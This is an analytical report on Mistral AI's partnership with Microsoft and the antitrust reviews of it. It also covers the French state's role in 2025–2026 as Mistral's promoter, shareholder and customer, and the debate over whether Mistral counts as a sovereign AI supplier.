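Microsoft had added Mistral 7B to Azure's catalogue in November 2023. The model's Apache licence let any company do that without asking Mistral, so the listing does not establish that the two companies were already discussing a partnership.

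A French finance ministry official, whom Reuters did not name, said on 27 February that the ministry had learned of the partnership the day before. The official called it "great news" and denied that France had known about the project while helping to write the AI Act.

No published document contradicts this denial, but it covers only what the ministry's own staff knew. Bpifrance, the state's investment bank, had invested in Mistral's first two rounds, and companies normally consult or at least inform their shareholders before issuing convertible bonds, so someone at the bank may well have heard of the deal before the press did. That would probably have been in early 2024, too late to have shaped the French position of the previous autumn.

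### Were the lawmakers misled?

Companies rarely disclose a deal before they sign it, and Mistral had no general duty to tell MEPs whom it was talking to. But if the talks had begun by early December, Mistral was presenting itself as Europe's alternative to the American giants while keeping quiet about its plans with one of them. Lawmakers would have wanted to know that, so their complaint would be partly fair.

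The idea that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf is much weaker. Mensch was already asking for lighter rules in June 2023, before Mistral had a product. Such rules would have saved Mistral money with or without a partner, and Germany's Aleph Alpha asked for much the same thing. Microsoft and OpenAI would have benefited too, but lawmakers could already see that before Mistral had any deal with Microsoft. The lobbying also failed on the point Benifei cared about most, because the final law kept the safety duties for models with systemic risk.

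Mensch replied on X on 28 February and, The Hindu reports, dismissed some of the commentary as "creative interpretations". He wrote that Microsoft had bought "a small convertible note alongside many other companies" and that Mistral remained an independent European company committed to open-weight models. He called the deal a reselling agreement and said that it and similar partnerships would speed up Mistral's growth. He asked for patience about new open models because computing power was scarce, writing that "1.5k H100s only got us this far". H100s were Nvidia's leading AI processors at the time.

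He was right about the size of the investment. OpenAI had received more than $10 billion from Microsoft, over 600 times as much. He was also right that Mistral needed distribution, since a large company will more readily add a model to its existing Azure bill than sign a contract with a start-up less than a year old. The need for computing power explains less of the deal, because the CMA found that Mistral was getting most of its computing from other suppliers.

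Yann Lechelle, a former head of the French cloud company Scaleway, accepted most of this but was still uneasy. He told Sifted that the deal was a logical opportunity for Mistral, but it showed how any major software product depends on the dominant cloud companies for distribution and strengthens them. This seems a better criticism than the one about a secret front, because it would hold even if Mistral had been completely open with the MEPs.

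### What the competition authorities examined

The European Commission said on 27 February that it was analysing the agreement as part of a wider review of deals between large technology companies and AI developers, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft’s tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024). EU merger rules apply only when one company gains "decisive influence" over another, through shareholder rights or contracts, as the competition lawyer Alex Haffner explained in The Next Web's *EU antitrust case against Microsoft-Mistral deal amounts to ‘decisive influence’* (2024). The Commission announced neither a formal investigation nor a public finding, and the analysis seems to have ended. By May 2024 the Commission was also expected to leave Microsoft's far larger investment in OpenAI alone because it fell short of a takeover, according to Gemmell's *Microsoft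 partnership with France’s Mistral AI won’t face British antitrust probe* (2024).

The British authority left a much fuller record. The CMA can review a deal only if two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", and the lowest degree of control that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect how the other company runs its business and sets its commercial strategy. A company can gain this influence through votes, a board seat, or the other company's dependence on it for money, supplies or customers.

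On 17 May 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained such influence. Its stake would be below 1%, with no veto or board seat, while other shareholders held an absolute majority of the votes. Azure would supply only a "relatively modest proportion" of the computing power Mistral had under contract. Mistral could sell its models elsewhere and already did through Amazon and the data company Snowflake. Joint research was only a possibility. The computing and distribution agreements did not require Mistral to get Microsoft's consent before acting.

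Some observers wondered why the CMA had looked at the deal at all. Hirst (2024) points out in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* that in earlier cases it had claimed jurisdiction over stakes of 15% and 16%, each with a board seat. He also reports that people in the industry worry that a test based on dependence could catch almost any contract between a cloud company and an AI developer. But the breadth of the test makes the result more convincing, because if Microsoft lacked even material influence, it almost certainly lacked the decisive influence that EU law requires.

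The CMA found that it had no power to review the deal, which is different from clearing it. It had no reason to ask when the talks began or what Mistral told lawmakers in 2023, because its test concerned Microsoft's power over Mistral's business once the agreement was in place. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether Mistral kept relevant facts from lawmakers, which it could have done without anyone else controlling it. The decision does make it harder to believe that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying, since even the finished agreement gave Microsoft no means of doing so.

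### The partnership in 2026

The partnership is now much larger. On 21 July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, Dastin reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Mistral had promised in 2024 to use Microsoft's data centres, but Microsoft now rents capacity from Mistral, according to AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026), and Azure customers can build software in Mistral's data centres in France.

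Microsoft has also added two more Mistral products, Medium 3.5 and the document reader OCR 4, to Foundry, its service for building AI applications. Organisations that run Microsoft's cloud software in their own data centres can use Mistral's open models there. Smith said combining American and European technology would give customers "continuous and assured access", which had become a selling point after the American order against Anthropic's models a month earlier.

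Smith said the new deal included no additional stake in Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) interprets this as a careful response to Brussels after the earlier scrutiny. But Microsoft's potential influence never came mainly from its shares. Under the CMA's reasoning, dependence also matters, and a customer that pays billions could have far more influence than the owner of a third of one percent. Neither company has disclosed the exact price or how much of Mistral's capacity Microsoft will take, so outsiders cannot yet judge how dependent Mistral will be on Microsoft.

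## The French state as promoter, investor and customer, 2025–2026

Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to rent computing capacity from Mistral, whose customers already included much of the French state. The state also owns shares in Mistral through Bpifrance, and Macron recommends the company's products in person. Outsiders can easily follow the promotion and can partly follow the contracts, but they know very little about the shareholding.

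### Macron as promoter

In February 2025, shortly before Paris hosted an international AI summit, Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. Presidents seldom recommend a specific app. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* reports that Le Chat was downloaded more than a million times in its first two weeks. Mistral had launched the mobile app only days before Macron's appeal, so nobody can tell how many of those downloads he prompted.

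At VivaTech in June 2025, Macron appeared with Mensch and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as Mistral presented Mistral Compute, a cloud service that runs on Nvidia's processors. Huang has also said that Macron telephoned large French companies on Mistral's behalf. If that is accurate, the calls probably mattered more than the television appeal, because large companies depend on the state for permits and diplomatic help, and their heads are reluctant to disappoint the president. But Huang had reasons to flatter both men, since Nvidia owns shares in Mistral and sells it chips.

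In September 2026 Mistral and Samsung, which was leading Mistral's latest financing round, held a signing at the Élysée, the president's palace. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was in France that week and announced a €1 billion film partnership with Macron, according to O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, in *La Machine #91*. Such signings are ordinary diplomacy, and other French industries get the same treatment.

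### What the state owns

Private investors led every round after the seed, and Bpifrance took part in all of them.

| Round | Sum raised | Valuation afterwards | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €385–450 million, depending on the report | About $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | About $6 billion | General Catalyst (US) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines |
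| September 2026 | €3 billion | Over €21 billion | Samsung, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity |

Part of the 80% increase in Mistral's latest valuation is the €3 billion in new cash. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) subtracts that cash and gets a value of about €18 billion before the round, about 54% above the previous valuation. If Mistral issued only new shares, the investors in this round received just under 14.3% of the company.

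The size of the French state's stake in Mistral is not publicly known. As with the first two rounds, the amount Bpifrance invested in the latest one is not public, and FW.MEDIA lists Bpifrance among the participants without giving a figure. Other public money has come from the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, which became a shareholder in September 2026, and from the Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU-backed fund managed by the private firm EQT.

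The secrecy is a fair complaint, but the investment has done well so far. A share bought in December 2023 would be worth roughly eight times as much today on paper, after allowing for the shares Mistral has issued since. Bpifrance also invested alongside private funds, and EU state-aid rules generally do not count public investment as a subsidy if it is made on the same terms as private investment. Bpifrance has not published its terms, which makes it harder to confirm that they were the same.

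The state bank, Bpifrance, is also a partner in a much larger project, a computing campus near Paris that it announced in May 2025 with Mistral, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The campus's planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts would be 28 times the combined capacity of two sites described in w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026), a 40-megawatt training site at Bruyères-le-Châtel and a 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis for running finished models.

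### The army and the public banks

The armed forces were the first of Mistral's large public customers. In March 2025 the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with Mistral to build closer strategic ties, the Ministère des Armées announced. Sébastien Lecornu, then minister for the armed forces and later prime minister, attended. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. It covers the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so the announcement does not show how much the armed forces will buy.

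Defence brings in between 10 and 15% of Mistral's revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). If Mistral reached its 2026 revenue target of €1 billion, that share would be worth €100–150 million, though Mistral also has military customers outside France. Mensch told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". This promise is attractive to armies, but it means that any limits on military use must come from the government.

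On 4 May 2026, the public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts announced its own framework with Mistral for generative AI tools and computing power. Nineteen organisations in the group joined the purchase, which starts with nearly 40,000 licences and may grow to 100,000 users. Caisse des Dépôts (2026) gave no price. At an assumed €10 per user per month, 40,000 licences would cost €4.8 million a year, excluding computing power. That is small compared with a €3 billion financing round, and Mistral may benefit more from the prestige of a public customer than from the revenue.

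Bpifrance is one of the nineteen buyers, and Caisse des Dépôts is one of Bpifrance's owners. The group therefore buys from a company in which it has a financial interest, and its purchases help raise the value of its stake. This is legal and fairly common in business, but it makes it harder to tell whether Mistral won on quality. The group's director general, Olivier Sichel, said that supporting French technology companies had become an essential mission and that public purchasing should serve it.

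Other state-owned companies followed that month. La Poste Groupe (2026) announced a three-year partnership in which its bank, La Banque Postale, will run Mistral's models on its own servers, after a year of testing. EDF (2026), the state electricity company, signed a five-year agreement and wants help with engineering, maintenance and building its next nuclear reactors. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) notes that no amount was published for the EDF agreement.

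### An assistant for a million civil servants

The civil service started with a trial of Mistral Medium, one of the company's closed models. In November 2025 the economy ministry and the state's digital directorate, DINUM, agreed to test it until June 2026. The test ran on servers from the French cloud company Outscale that meet SecNumCloud, France's security standard for sensitive data. Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) capped the ministry's contribution at €129,849.19 and said the test should guide purchasing decisions from mid-2026.

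On 16 June 2026 Lecornu, by now prime minister, announced that the assistant would go from 10,000 testers to about a million state employees. He also announced €655 million for AI. News coverage often reported the two together, and Stanciuc (2026), in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*, called Mistral the most obvious beneficiary.

The €655 million comes from the national investment plan France 2030 and is meant for infrastructure, computing power, research, companies and industrial sectors, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). Mistral could receive money in several of these categories, but the government has not published a share for the company. The total is neither a grant to Mistral nor the price of the assistant.

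It is also unclear when the €655 million will be spent. *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) points out that the 2027 budget bill, presented on 1 October, has no article on AI and does not clearly show the sum. Past spending was far lower. *AI and the public administration* (IGAS, 2026), a report by government inspectors, puts spending for 2023–2025 at €8.7 million for DINUM, €26.2 million for the ministries and €18.7 million for the employment service France Travail, a total of €53.6 million across all suppliers.

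By October the government was considering limits on civil servants' use of AI, because suppliers charge by the token and the bills were growing, according to La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026). Such limits could reduce Mistral's revenue from its million potential users.

The only exact figure for public money is the economy ministry's €129,849.19. The total must be much higher, since it includes Bpifrance's shares and several large contracts, but the published documents contain too little information for even a rough estimate.

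### Can Mistral compete with the best?

Macron said in June 2026 that Mistral competes with the best American and Chinese models, but independent scores contradict this. Mistral's flagship at the time was Medium 3.5. Even the stronger Large 4, released in October, scored less than half as high as the leading closed models on the Intelligence Index and below two open Chinese models. In November, eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) still described Mistral as behind its American and Chinese competitors.

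Mensch seems to have known that the company needed a better model. In June he promised a new open-weight model for the summer (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »*). In September he was still saying that competitive models would arrive "very soon".

A government clerk may not need the best model, though. *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by the government's reform directorate (DITP), surveyed testers in the economy and justice ministries. Of these testers, 75% considered the assistant useful in their jobs and 65% would recommend it to a colleague, but 57% said that other generative AI tools met their needs better. One tester said ChatGPT was a step ahead, with fuller and better structured answers.

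The evaluators also timed about 30 volunteers on two tasks. With the assistant, summarising a six-page document took 28 minutes instead of 33, and answering a chain of emails took 19 instead of 21. Independent markers scored the assisted work about one point higher out of 20. The gains are modest and the sample is very small, and the evaluators warn against generalising from the results. The survey also overrepresents senior staff, who made up 86% of respondents. The evaluation suggests that the assistant is good enough for routine office work, but it gives no reason to choose Mistral over a better model.

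### The dispute over AI sovereignty

The case for the French policy has to rest on sovereignty, and it became much stronger in June 2026, when an American order kept foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks. Lecornu said France should not depend on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access, as quoted in Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). A ministry that had built its work around those models would have had to stop that work or switch models at once. The order showed that the risk was real, though it did not cause the French policy, since the civil service trial had begun six months earlier.

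Market concentration is another argument for state support. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026). A few large public orders can keep an alternative supplier in business while it tries to catch up. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told the parliamentary inquiry under oath that start-ups need full order books above all (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026). Her colleague David Amiel told the same hearing that 80% of European spending on cloud services and software goes to American suppliers.

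Critics answer that Mistral is less independent than it looks. The MP Antoine Valentin objects in his written question *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* that its main investors are not European. Mensch has put foreign capital at less than 30%, according to a May 2026 article on longform.social. Both can be right, because a start-up's founders and employees usually keep a large part of the shares. Mensch's figure also predates the Samsung round. If the whole round had come from abroad and bought new shares, a foreign holding of 30% would have grown to about 40%. Some of the money was European, so the real figure should be lower. Foreign investors would still not have a majority, though their contracts may give them rights beyond those attached to their shares.

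Dependence on chips is a more serious problem. The processors in Mistral's data centres would keep working after an American export ban, but Mistral could not buy new ones and would fall behind within a few years as the old ones aged. French support for Mistral therefore protects the state against suddenly losing access to a model, but not against a long dispute with the United States.

Whether Mistral counts as a "sovereign" supplier depends on the definition. Le Hénanff wants public buyers to prefer European suppliers, and France is working with Germany on criteria such as the location of a company's headquarters, data and operating staff. Mistral would easily meet those criteria, but might not if they also covered shareholders and chips. Electron Libre argues that Mistral has turned its technical weakness into a selling point by offering local installation and control over data. That is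 a legitimate offer as long as buyers know they are giving up some quality for it.

The charge of favouritism is partly justified. France supports other companies too, and its domestic intelligence service chose the French company ChapsVision to replace the American firm Palantir. But France has hardly any other domestic candidates for large language models. H Company, another Paris AI start-up, lost the last of its five founders to Microsoft in 2026. This shortage is also a reason for caution, because a state that depends on one supplier loses bargaining power over prices. The civil service trial could have compared Mistral with an open model from another developer on the same French servers, which would have shown what France gives up by preferring Mistral.

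France also cannot count on European funding. According to French Tech Journal's *La Machine #86*, the EU refused to fund the French military project Arcadia, although France and Germany have discussed the platform as a possible basis for an alternative to Palantir's software. In France, Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls the €655 million derisory compared with the hundreds of billions that Americans are investing, and perhaps too late.

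### Mistral after Macron

At a conference in California in November 2026, a moderator called Mistral "sort of a personal project of Macron's" and asked how it would do under Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate leading the polls for the April 2027 presidential election. Mensch replied, "We are not a personal project of Macron." He said Macron had helped the company the way the American president promotes American technology around the world.

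The comparison is fair for speeches and telephone calls but less so for other support, because the French state also owns part of the company it promotes, and American politicians have several leading AI developers to choose from. Mensch's denial is still mostly right, since private investors led every funding round and, by his figures, about 70% of Mistral's sales come from outside France.

Mensch expects support to continue whoever wins the presidency, because politicians of every kind now see AI as important. He has met some of the candidates and found that many "are not technical". The armed forces' agreement runs until the end of 2028 and EDF's until 2031, so the next president will inherit both. But a framework agreement only makes it easy to place orders, and a government that lost interest in Mistral could let the armed forces' agreement expire without ordering much.
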